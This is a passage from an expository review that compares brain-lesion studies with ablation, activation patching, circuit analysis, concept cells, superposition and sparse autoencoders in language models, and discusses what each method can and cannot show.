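Roll and colleagues damaged five language models, each with about a billion parameters, by zeroing between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix at a time. They recorded symptoms such as repetition and unclear meaning. Setting the weights to their mean values instead gave broadly similar results, so the main findings do not seem to depend on zeroing. Still, they describe their lesions as a stress test of the model, not as a measure of what a component normally does.

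### Swapping activations between two inputs

Activation patching uses counterfactual replacement to make a controlled comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three passes through the network. In the first two, the experimenter runs the model on a clean input, such as "The key to the cabinets", and a corrupted input, such as "The keys to the cabinets", and saves the activations. In the third, she runs one of the inputs again but replaces one component's activation with the value it had on the other input.

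She might score the output by how strongly it favours "is" over "are" as the next word. Say the score is +4 for the clean input and −4 for the corrupted one. Putting a head's clean activation into the corrupted run raises the score from −4 to +2, which restores 6 of the 8 points, or 75%. This is called denoising, and it tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, she does the reverse and puts the head's corrupted activation into the clean run. If the score falls only from +4 to +3, the loss is just an eighth of the gap. The head can provide most of the information needed for the behaviour, but other parts can evidently provide it too.

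Patching every component separately takes a long time in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with a little calculus. If a is a component's activation in the run to be changed, a′ is its value in the other run, and M is the score, then

change in M ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

The gradient ∂M/∂a measures how fast the score changes when the activation changes slightly. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component, so the whole search needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

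The estimate is good if the score changes in a straight line between a and a′, but it can fail badly if the score has levelled off. For example, suppose M equals a up to a limit of 1, and the activation goes from 3 to 0. The true change is −1, but the score is flat at a = 3, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero. Averaging the gradient over points between the two values corrects the estimate in this example, because the average is 1/3 and −3 × 1/3 = −1. Makou and colleagues note that EAP-IG, a method built on this idea, has the best average performance on a standard benchmark for finding circuits. Experimenters still usually patch the most promising components in full to check the estimates.

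### When either of two parts is enough

Even exact patching can miss an important part if another part does the same job. Two such parts, A and B, can each do the job alone, unlike a pair that can do it only together.

| Test | Either A or B is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | No loss | Complete loss |
| Remove A and B | Complete loss | Complete loss |
| Restore only A after removing both | Full recovery | No recovery |
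| Shapley value of each part | ½ | ½ |

When either of two parts can support an ability on its own, an experimenter who removes one part at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both and then restoring one at a time will make each seem responsible for the whole ability.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for an ability among parts. A part's Shapley value is the amount it adds when all the parts are removed and then restored one by one, averaged over all possible orders. Suppose there are two parts, A and B. If either is enough for the ability, A adds 1 when it is restored first and nothing when it is restored second, so its value is ½. If both are needed, A adds nothing when it is restored first and 1 when it is restored second, so its value is again ½. Shapley values therefore give credit to redundant parts, which removing one part at a time does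 not, but they don't distinguish a pair of substitutes from a pair that must work together. A model with 1,024 attention heads also has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible combinations of intact and removed heads, so researchers can only sample them.

In primates, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain can each send commands for rapid eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, animals that permanently lose one of these structures have only a temporary deficit, while animals that lose both have a lasting deficit.

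In language models, the evidence for redundancy can be less direct. When Roll and colleagues moved from their small models to one with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, but damaging several layers at once did. Zeroing a quarter of the weights in one of the MLP matrices caused 41% of outputs to fall into repetitive loops, while equal damage to one of the attention matrices left the rate at 2%. Redundancy between layers would explain why damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, but so would the fact that one layer is a smaller share of a larger model.

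### The rest of the system reacts

Removing a part may also disturb other parts that did not depend on its information. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found this in rats and songbirds. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Injecting muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the motor cortex severely disrupted the skill in all five rats tested. The usual conclusion would be that the motor cortex was needed to perform the skill.

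The bigger experiment began by accident, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. An injection damaged one rat's motor cortex, and the team then destroyed that part of the cortex permanently. Ten days later, the rat could still press the lever correctly, although it had not practised since the lesion. Earlier rats with such lesions had also kept the skill.

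In zebra finches, a small area called Nif sends signals to HVC, which is essential for song. Birds injected with muscimol in Nif were singing within about 20 minutes, but their song resembled the unstructured babble of young birds or of adults without an HVC. Injecting the same dose slightly above Nif had no such effect. Yet birds with permanent Nif lesions sang normally when they resumed singing two days later.

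Otchy and colleagues then recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. The lesion succeeded in 4 of 11 birds. Activity in HVC dropped sharply at once and recovered over the following hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the birds were singing as before, and by the third the activity in HVC had regained its old pattern. HVC's activity changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif. HVC probably depended on steady excitation from Nif and needed time to adjust its sensitivity, much like the later layers in the zero-ablation example.

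Recovery alone would not have proved this, because, as *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out, an animal may recover either because the damaged area was never directly involved or because another area has taken over its job. Otchy and colleagues had chosen skills that the animals could not practise in the meantime, which makes relearning unlikely. In other cases, another area does take over. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, mice regained eye movements through changes on one side of their frontal cortex while the other side was suppressed.

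Compensation can also happen within a single trial. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, studied mice that had to hold a planned movement in mind during a delay. Neurons on both sides of the premotor cortex carried activity that predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the information about the coming movement did not return. The undisturbed side had evidently restored the other. When they cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two hemispheres, each side could still maintain the plan on its own. Silencing only one side would therefore have given a poor idea of its normal contribution.

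Language models also compensate for damage, even though their weights stay fixed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath et al. (2023) removed the output of one attention layer and found that a later layer partly compensated by changing its own output. This involves no learning, because the later layer performs the same calculation on a different input. The models were trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, so training with missing parts cannot explain the effect.

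In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from several models and tested whether later parts of each model compensated for the loss on ordinary text. This self-repair was common but incomplete, and its size varied between inputs. On some inputs, the later parts overcompensated.

Part of this repair comes from a routine step near the end of a transformer that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream is the vector (6, 8), which has length 10, and the first number measures support for the correct answer. Rescaled to length 1, the vector has a support of 0.6. Removing a head that contributed (3, 0) leaves (3, 8). Dividing by the old length would reduce support to 0.3, but the new length is about 8.54, so rescaling gives 0.35. The rescaling recovers about a sixth of the loss without any other component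 taking over the head's function.

Because of self-repair, an ordinary ablation can understate what a head normally contributes. To measure the direct contribution, an experimenter can remove the head while holding all later components at their original activations. This measurement doesn't show whether the model can do without the head, and it is practically impossible to make in an animal.

### Separating learning from performance

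In *Localization of a Memory Trace in the Mammalian Brain*, Krupa, Thompson and Thompson (1993) silenced a region only during training, as in the test from the first section, to find where rabbits learn to blink at a tone. They injected muscimol into the part of the cerebellum where small lesions abolish the blink. The rabbits did not blink at the tone during training or after the drug wore off, and then had to learn from the beginning.

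Other rabbits were trained while the red nucleus, a relay from the cerebellum to the muscles that close the eyelid, was silenced. They too failed to blink at the tone during training, but they blinked at it as soon as the red nucleus recovered, so they had learned without it.

The cerebellar result alone could mean that the memory forms further along the route, but only with signals from the cerebellum. Krupa and Thompson's later experiment makes that unlikely, because rabbits learned while the fibres leaving the cerebellum were blocked. The loss also doesn't look like the temporary disturbance in the finches, because rabbits with permanent lesions at the cerebellar site do not regain the blink. The experiments still don't show exactly where in the region the learning happens. The silenced tissue included a deep nucleus and some of the cortex above it, and either or both could have changed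 during training.

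## Do language, reasoning and social understanding use separate parts?

Researchers use brain scans to see where activity rises during language and reasoning tasks. They also study people who have had a stroke or another brain injury, since they can't lesion healthy brains to test whether the two abilities use separate parts.

The scans usually follow a *localiser* design, which compares two conditions that differ in the ability of interest and as little as possible otherwise. To find a person's language areas, experimenters show them English sentences and strings of invented words, such as "REDENTION ZOOD CRE" from *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025). Both conditions involve looking at letters, so subtracting one response from the other largely cancels out the activity in visual areas. The remaining activity is mostly in the frontal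 and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere.

Other contrasts identify other areas. Hard problems activate the *multiple-demand network*, which includes frontal and parietal areas on both sides, more than easy problems do. Stories about someone's false belief activate a *theory-of-mind network*, mainly where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, more than stories about an outdated photograph or map. Both kinds of story involve a false representation, but only the first kind involves one in a person's mind. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) add a fourth network, for reasoning about the physical world, which Fischer and colleagues described in 2016.

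*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, whose damage was limited to the language areas. These people had severe problems with language but could still largely do arithmetic, reason and work out what others believed. This is causal evidence that adults can do these things without intact language areas. It doesn't show whether someone could understand language without the multiple-demand or theory-of-mind areas.

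Localisers can make abilities look more separate than they are. Suppose language and arithmetic both depend on an area that responds as strongly to non-words as to sentences, and as strongly to easy sums as to hard ones. Subtracting the control responses removes this area from both maps, so the maps may not overlap even if the two abilities rely mostly on the same areas. Murphy and Woolnough have criticised research on the language network for relying too heavily on selective fMRI responses, according to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025).

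But the network doesn't seem to be a product of the contrast alone. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* describes a study that first identified a candidate network in each person by finding areas whose activity rose and fell together. This network then responded selectively to meaningful sentences, while its neighbours responded little or became less active.

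Scans can also miss differences within the network. Nearly every language task activates the same areas, yet damage to different areas causes very different deficits, according to *Remapping and Reconnecting the Language Network after Stroke*. Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, argue that no single area of cortex can account for language, which depends on interactions across widespread areas and the fibres between them. This is compatible with a specialised language network made up of many areas.

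### Localisers in language models

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same method to language models. They presented 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 items long, and recorded the output of every layer. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, this gives 131,072 units. They used a statistical test to rank the units by how much more strongly they responded to sentences than to non-words, and called the top 1% the model's language network.

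Setting these units to zero severely impaired the models' language. Given "The quick brown fox", one model produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were zeroed instead. Across ten models, zeroing just 0.125% of units in this way noticeably reduced scores on tests of grammar and language understanding, while zeroing random units had little effect.

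The other localisers gave mixed results. In just three of ten models, removing the multiple-demand units hurt performance on hard mathematics problems more than removing random units did. In four, removing the theory-of-mind units hurt performance on theory-of-mind tasks more than removing random units did.

The experiment also did not show that reasoning survives the loss of the language units. A language model receives every problem as text, so a model that cannot understand sentences will fail every problem. In an article for the researchers' university (Petersen, 2025), team member Martin Schrimpf compared the damaged models to people who have had strokes, but said the team had not tested whether other abilities were intact.

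Hanna and colleagues offer another explanation for the collapse. Some neurons in language models have outputs up to 20 times larger than those of others in the same layer, and even storing these outputs less precisely can ruin a model's performance. A localiser that selects units with large differences in activation may pick these neurons, and zeroing them would damage everything the model does. The statistical test used by AlKhamissi and colleagues takes variability into account, so a large output alone would not get a neuron selected. But a small random set of units would usually miss such neurons, so the random control does not rule out this explanation.

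*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives more reason for doubt. It tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Removing the units that the localiser ranked highest was no more damaging than removing random units. In one set of mathematics problems, removing the lowest-ranked units did the most harm. On all three theory-of-mind tests, performance fell more when the researchers removed units found by the mathematics localiser than when they removed units found by the theory-of-mind localiser.

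The method may work better with closely matched conditions. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical versions of them, covering 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. They found that different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, relied on the same units.

### Comparing circuits

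Hanna and colleagues looked instead for circuits, sets of components and connections that carry out a task. They chose five tasks that depend on the form of language, such as subject–verb agreement, and five that also require knowledge or reasoning, such as naming a country's capital. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they found circuits that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance while the rest of the model received misleading activations.

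The circuits for the formal tasks shared few connections, whereas they should share many if these models had a unified language network. The median overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal task and another kind of task.

Running one task's circuit on another task showed a clearer division. On a scale where 1 is the full model's performance, the median score was 0.11 when both tasks were formal, 0.14 when neither was, and 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction, when only one was. Hanna and colleagues think this measure is informative because it gives more weight to the most important connections. Still, a circuit for one formal task usually did very badly on another formal task.

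Han and colleagues examined six larger models, with between 24 and 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". The researchers used attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron in the MLP blocks contributed to the correct answer, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

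On average, two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In the smallest model, each task had 1,311 top neurons, and two tasks typically shared about 260 of them within a domain and about 80 across domains. The domains therefore use fairly distinct sets of neurons, but the sets are far from independent, since two random sets of that size would share only one or two neurons.

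Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons mattered by replacing the activations of the top neurons for one task while the model worked on another. For instance, they could find neurons that mattered for subject–verb agreement, run the model on "86 + 15", and give those neurons the activations they would have had for "86 + 16". These replacements lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

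| Domain of the neurons | Tasks | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Accuracy lost within domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning weighs heavily in the averages because it accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within domains would be about 19 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy lost was not statistically significant.

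The domains also shared many layers, so a search for a single reasoning layer would have missed this organisation. Most of their top neurons were in the middle and later layers, although language also had a substantial number in early layers.

### Could shared wording explain the result?

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. To check whether this shared wording explained the pattern, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 did well on the language tasks but failed the reasoning tasks, usually because it chose the same answer for both problems in a pair. Its separation between domains was much weaker, and nearly disappeared without the language tasks.

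So the prompts and the method do not produce the full pattern in every model. But GPT-2 is a limited control. If a model barely distinguishes "86 + 15" from "86 + 16", attribution patching has little to measure, and the scores it gives neurons may be mostly noise.

A more direct check grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the four domains and 0 is chance, grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, compared with 0.39 for the best measure of similarity in meaning and 0.12 for a simple measure of shared vocabulary. In a regression that controlled for prompt similarity, tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons. But this effect was much smaller with the best measure of meaning (0.14) than with the other three measures (0.38–0.47), so similarity in meaning probably explains part of the overlap.

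The separation also depends on how many neurons count as important. When Han and colleagues counted the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap within domains was only 1.4 times the overlap between them. In one model, ablating that many neurons lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. Li and Subramani also found that circuits are not always specific to their tasks.

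The size of the effect also depends on the type of ablation. In the same model, replacing the activations of formal-reasoning neurons with those from the alternative problem lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, but replacing them with their averages lowered scores by only 8.0. For physical reasoning, the drops were 14.9 and 1.8 points. The first method inserts evidence for a wrong answer, whereas the second only removes useful information. The neurons can evidently change the answer, but the model can often answer correctly without them.

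The match with the human brain is even less certain. Han and colleagues note that many of their tasks have never been tested in brain scans, so they had to assign those tasks to human brain networks based on what the networks are known to do.

### Do damaged language models develop aphasia?

If language models and brains organise language in similar ways, damage to either might produce similar errors. Roll and colleagues tested this by comparing text from their damaged models with 6,000 texts from people, 5,000 of them written by people with one of five types of aphasia. An automated test scored all the texts for the same symptoms.

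The damaged models showed every symptom in the test, but in different proportions from people with aphasia. Damage to MLP blocks tended to cause vague, repetitive or off-topic text, while damage to attention had relatively more effect on fluency and the forms of words. Damage to early layers mostly affected grammar and meaning. Some damaged models resembled one type of human aphasia more than another, but Roll and colleagues warn that such a match can hide large differences in the number and mixture of symptoms. They conclude that human aphasia reflects how the brain happens to be organised and is not an inevitable result of damage to any system that uses language.

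Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They argue that interpretability, the study of how artificial networks work inside, needs an outside standard, because a model can lose 40% of its layers and still do well on some benchmarks. They propose to use data from people with strokes:

1. They fitted a formula that predicts the location of a person's brain damage from the types of error the person makes, using 214 people for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion.
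2. They added random noise to the weights of a model with 13 billion parameters, one layer at a time, and gave it the same tests.
3. They entered the model's errors into the formula to obtain a predicted brain lesion.
4. They compared this prediction with the average lesion of the five people whose errors were most like the model's, and with averages from five random people.

In 67.1% of cases for picture naming and 68.3% for sentence completion, the prediction was closer to the lesions of the people who made similar errors. The correlation rose only slightly, by an average of 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

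This test says little about the inside of the language model. Fridriksson and colleagues fitted the formula to the same people whose lesions they later used to check it. It should therefore predict roughly the right lesion for any set of errors that resembles a real patient's, even if someone made up the errors. A useful outside standard would have to show that damage to a particular layer predicts something that its errors alone do not. (Three of the researchers also have ties to a company, and the method for predicting lesions is patented.)

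Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, used brain scans of 112 healthy native speakers of English, Chinese or French, recorded while they listened to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes. For each small volume of brain, a linear formula predicted activity from a language model's activations for the same text. Cui and colleagues then set selected weights to zero in six multilingual models and measured how much worse the predictions became.

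Removing 1% of weights from a core that mattered for all three languages reduced the correlation between predicted and actual activity by 60.32%. Removing weights that mattered mainly for one language had a smaller effect, strongest in native speakers of that language. English and French overlapped more with each other than with Chinese.

The result for the shared core is hard to interpret because the damage was severe. One model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 6.75 to almost 3.8 million, far worse than choosing words at random. Such a model would probably be bad at predicting anything related to language. Random ablation did less harm, but Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this does not settle the matter. A fairer control would remove other weights until the model became equally bad at language. The smaller, language-specific lesions are better evidence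 because they left the models largely working.

### Why might specialisation arise?

Researchers have also used image-recognition networks to study why brains specialise. According to *A tale of two lexica*, Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained two networks of the same design, one to recognise faces and the other to recognise objects. Each network did worse at the task it wasn't trained on than the network trained for it, which may only reflect the lack of training. Han and colleagues describe a more informative result from the same study. A single network trained on both tasks developed separate groups of components for faces and objects, although nobody had built this division into it.

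One explanation for specialisation in brains is that it saves energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and it can use less if each kind of task has its own neurons, because most neurons can then stay quiet during any one task. But training does not penalise a language model for having many active neurons. If Han and colleagues are right that these models also develop specialisation, then pressure to save energy is not necessary for it, although it may still have contributed in brains.

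They suggest that specialisation prevents interference. A reader of a detective novel may have to follow the grammar, guess a suspect's motives and work out the path of a bullet at the same time. Separate neurons would keep these computations from disrupting one another. Separate neurons would also let the system learn more about one subject without damaging what it has learned about another. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. Researchers could test it directly by training similar models on material that requires these abilities either together or separately, and comparing how much the models specialise.

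Language models are also not a fully independent case, because they learn from text written by people. Some of their boundaries between social, physical and formal reasoning may come from how people write about these subjects. We also cannot use the models to explain why human networks occupy particular patches of cortex, because the order of neurons within an MLP block is arbitrary.

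## Are there single neurons for single concepts?

Han and colleagues needed more than a thousand neurons to account for a single task. The "grandmother cell" hypothesis makes a much stronger claim about location, that one neuron stands for one person or thing, so a particular cell fires when you see, hear or think of your grandmother and at no other time. According to Quian Quiroga's *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, Jerome Lettvin introduced the grandmother example, and William James, Jerzy Konorski and Horace Barlow proposed similar cells under other names.

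Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, define the idea in a form that experimenters could in principle test. Activity above some threshold in one neuron must indicate that one particular entity is present, and nothing else. A person's grandmother cell would therefore have to respond to their grandmother's face, name and voice, and to nothing else they know. Nobody can directly check that a cell ignores everything else, because an adult recognises tens of thousands of things and a recording session has time for about a hundred pictures. The hypothesis allows a brain to have thousands of identical grandmother cells, as long as each represents only her.

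Passing this test would show only that an observer can read the concept from the cell. For causal localisation, silencing the cell (or all its copies) would have to impair recognition of the grandmother and of nobody else.

### Concept cells in the human brain

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and fine wires at the tips can record individual neurons. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight such patients in the medial temporal lobe, the inner part of the temporal lobe that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, they saw three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response.

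The recordings contained 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from small clusters of neurons that could not be separated. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same individual or object. One neuron in the hippocampus fired an average of 4.85 times between 300 and 600 milliseconds after a picture of the actress Jennifer Aniston appeared. It was nearly silent for most of the other pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another neuron responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry, including those of her dressed as Catwoman, as well as to a drawing of her and her written name. Shared visual features cannot explain why it responded to both her face and her written name.

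A third signal came from a cluster that responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient thought both buildings were the opera house, so the response may have depended on what he or she took them to be.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each cell stands for one concept. Eight of the 51 signals responded to two different individuals or objects. The researchers also pointed out that they had tested only a tiny fraction of what the patients knew, so if each cell responded to a single concept, they would have been very lucky to find that concept in half an hour.

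Newer recordings show that a wider range of things can excite a single neuron. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* (2024) describes a neuron that responded to a picture of a banana, its smell and the written word. Another responded to liquorice in all three forms, and also to the smell of anise, a common ingredient of liquorice sweets. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) show a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, the star of the series. They attribute such paired responses to associations learned from experience.

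These cells also fire when there is nothing to see. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, had 17 patients memorise a story built around up to twelve pictures. They found 314 cells or clusters that responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of these also responded to the written name. In the hippocampus and amygdala, these cells fired more while the patient was trying to recall their item, before the picture reappeared. (The figure of "exactly one picture" owes something to selection, since the researchers left out 25 cells that responded to more than one.)

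A concept cell seems to indicate who or what is in a memory, but not which memory it is. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) put the same person or place into two different stories. Of 33 cells that responded to one of these people or places, only one responded differently to the two stories during learning, and none of the 22 testable during recall did. A decoder using all the recorded cells identified the person or place 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, where chance was 50%. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* likewise reports that largely separate neurons respond to content and context, and that only 50 respond to specific combinations of a picture and a question.

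### How many cells respond to each concept?

Experimenters find these cells in session after session, which is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that each concept is represented by just one of the billion or so neurons in the medial temporal lobes. If that were true, an experimenter who recorded 42 neurons and showed 88 pictures would expect 42 × 88 / 10⁹ matches per session, or about one match in every 270,000 sessions.

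Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this argument into an estimate. They used 34 sessions with 11 patients and a total of 1,425 neurons or clusters. The quantity they wanted was the sparseness a, the fraction of all stimuli to which a neuron responds. They assumed that every neuron had the same a and responded independently of the others, and used Bayes' rule to work out which values of a were likely given the number of pictures that produced a response. The average estimate was 0.54%, which implies:

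- neurons per concept ≈ 0.0054 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 5 million
- concepts per neuron ≈ 0.0054 × (10,000 to 30,000) ≈ 50 to 150

An adult can recognise an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 objects. If the brain divided a billion neurons equally among 10,000 concepts, each concept would have 100,000 identical grandmother cells, and each cell would respond to 0.01% of concepts. The estimated share is 0.54%, which is 54 times as high.

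The model predicts the number of effective pictures much better than the number of responsive neurons. With a = 0.54%, the chance that a neuron responds to at least one of 88 pictures is 1 − 0.9946⁸⁸, or 38%, so about 16 neurons out of 42 should respond. The actual average was 7.9. The model predicted 17.9 effective pictures, and the actual number was 16.4. Waydo and colleagues judged the overall agreement to be very good, but the shortage of responsive neurons suggests that a few neurons produced a disproportionate share of the responses.

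Magyar and Collins confirmed this with later data. A model with a single value of *a* for all neurons fitted extremely badly, while a model with two groups of neurons fitted the hippocampal data well. In the two-group model, 7% of neurons respond to 2.6% of stimuli, and the other 93% respond to 0.1%. On these figures, a neuron that responds to exactly one of 100 pictures has about an 86% chance of belonging to the nearly silent group. Neurons in that group are far more selective than Waydo and colleagues' average, but each would still respond to 10 to 30 concepts in a person who knows 10,000 to 30,000.

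Some neurons may be even more selective. An electrode can have well over a hundred neurons within range, but experimenters typically identify only one to five, because most stay silent throughout the session. The patients also saw mostly familiar people and places, which may produce more responses than unfamiliar ones. Waydo and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound. They also consider whether the cells signal that something is familiar or recently seen. In that case, a cell might respond to one or a few of the hundreds of items the memory system is currently tracking.

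The calculation makes it very unlikely that the cells experimenters have found are each the only cell for their concept, but it doesn't prove that no grandmother cells exist. Collins and Jin argue in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* that such cells could store information efficiently, although they would need other cells with a distributed code to work alongside them.

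### A concept or a region of similar pictures?

A rival account is that these cells respond to a range of similar-looking things. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, showed 500 photographs from 50 categories to 14 patients. They used activity in the visual part of the temporal lobe to build a space in which similar objects lie close together, with dimensions such as natural versus artificial. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe tended to respond to objects within one region of this space. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* (2025) reports the same kind of code in recordings of 3,173 neurons. On this account, the Jennifer Aniston neuron would also respond to other pictures close enough to hers in the space.

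Arruda and Quian Quiroga object to a study that reached a similar conclusion about faces. The study showed each picture only once and used a low threshold for counting a response, so many of the responses could be false positives. Cells that responded to one identity also took about 438 milliseconds to do so, which is long for visual recognition and fits better with memory.

Responses to written names are the best evidence against a purely visual account. But only 86 of Niediek and colleagues' 314 selective cells responded to the name as well as the picture, so visual similarity could still explain many of the others.

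Hippocampal neurons can also take part in a distributed code for meaning. Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons while people listened to stories (*A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, 2025). The neurons' joint activity reflected each word's meaning in context, although individual neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories.

### Superposition

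Neurons in artificial networks often respond to unrelated things too, partly because of superposition, the overlap of directions described in the first section. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) notes that superposition arises when a network has more concepts than neurons.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and must represent three features, A, B and C. It can place them 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2)

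A later layer can detect A by taking the dot product of the activation with A's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only A is present, the result is 1. If only B or C is present, it is −½, which becomes zero. Two neurons can therefore represent three features perfectly if no two of them ever occur together. If A and B are both present, the activation is (½, √3/2), and each of them reads as ½ instead of 1. A network can work despite such errors if the features rarely coincide.

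The first neuron's activation changes in response to A, B and C, which might be a French verb, a legal citation and the colour red. Each feature still has a precise direction, but no neuron responds to only one of them.

A neuron that responds to only one thing may still have little control over the output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for neurons linked to the language a model had to answer in. Several neurons perfectly distinguished Arabic from the other languages, but no single neuron controlled the output language. Hu and colleagues cite work on image-recognition networks in which a neuron's selectivity poorly predicted its importance for the task.

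### Rewriting an activation as a few features

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. For an activation x, it computes

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

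ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f gives the strength of each feature, and it can have tens of thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and a larger λ usually means that fewer are active. The columns of W_d have a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the features and lengthening the columns.

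Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it stands for. They can also change its strength and observe the effect on the model. A concept that is spread over thousands of neurons may correspond to one number in f. The same kind of change of coordinates isolated a fact in the small matrix of the first section, but here an algorithm chooses the coordinates.

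More than one set of coordinates can describe the same activation. In the example above, a dictionary containing A and B can rebuild the activation (½, √3/2) exactly as A + B, with a total strength of 2. But the activation has length 1, so a dictionary that contains its direction can rebuild it with one feature of strength 1. The penalty is lower for the second description, even if the network combined two separate features. If A meant "red" and B meant "triangle", the autoencoder might learn a single feature for red triangles. The size of the dictionary and the value of λ affect which description it finds.

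Hu and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoder features are not the only way to decompose a model's activity. Individual features can change when researchers retrain the autoencoder, while the larger subspaces that groups of features occupy are more reproducible. The claim that a concept has its own feature is therefore relative to the set of features that a particular autoencoder learned.

### Entity cells in language models

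Superposition makes it unlikely that a single neuron represents a single concept, but does not rule it out. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven language models for "entity cells", neurons that respond to a particular person, place or other entity regardless of which fact about it is in question. Earlier searches for "knowledge neurons" had looked for neurons tied to particular facts.

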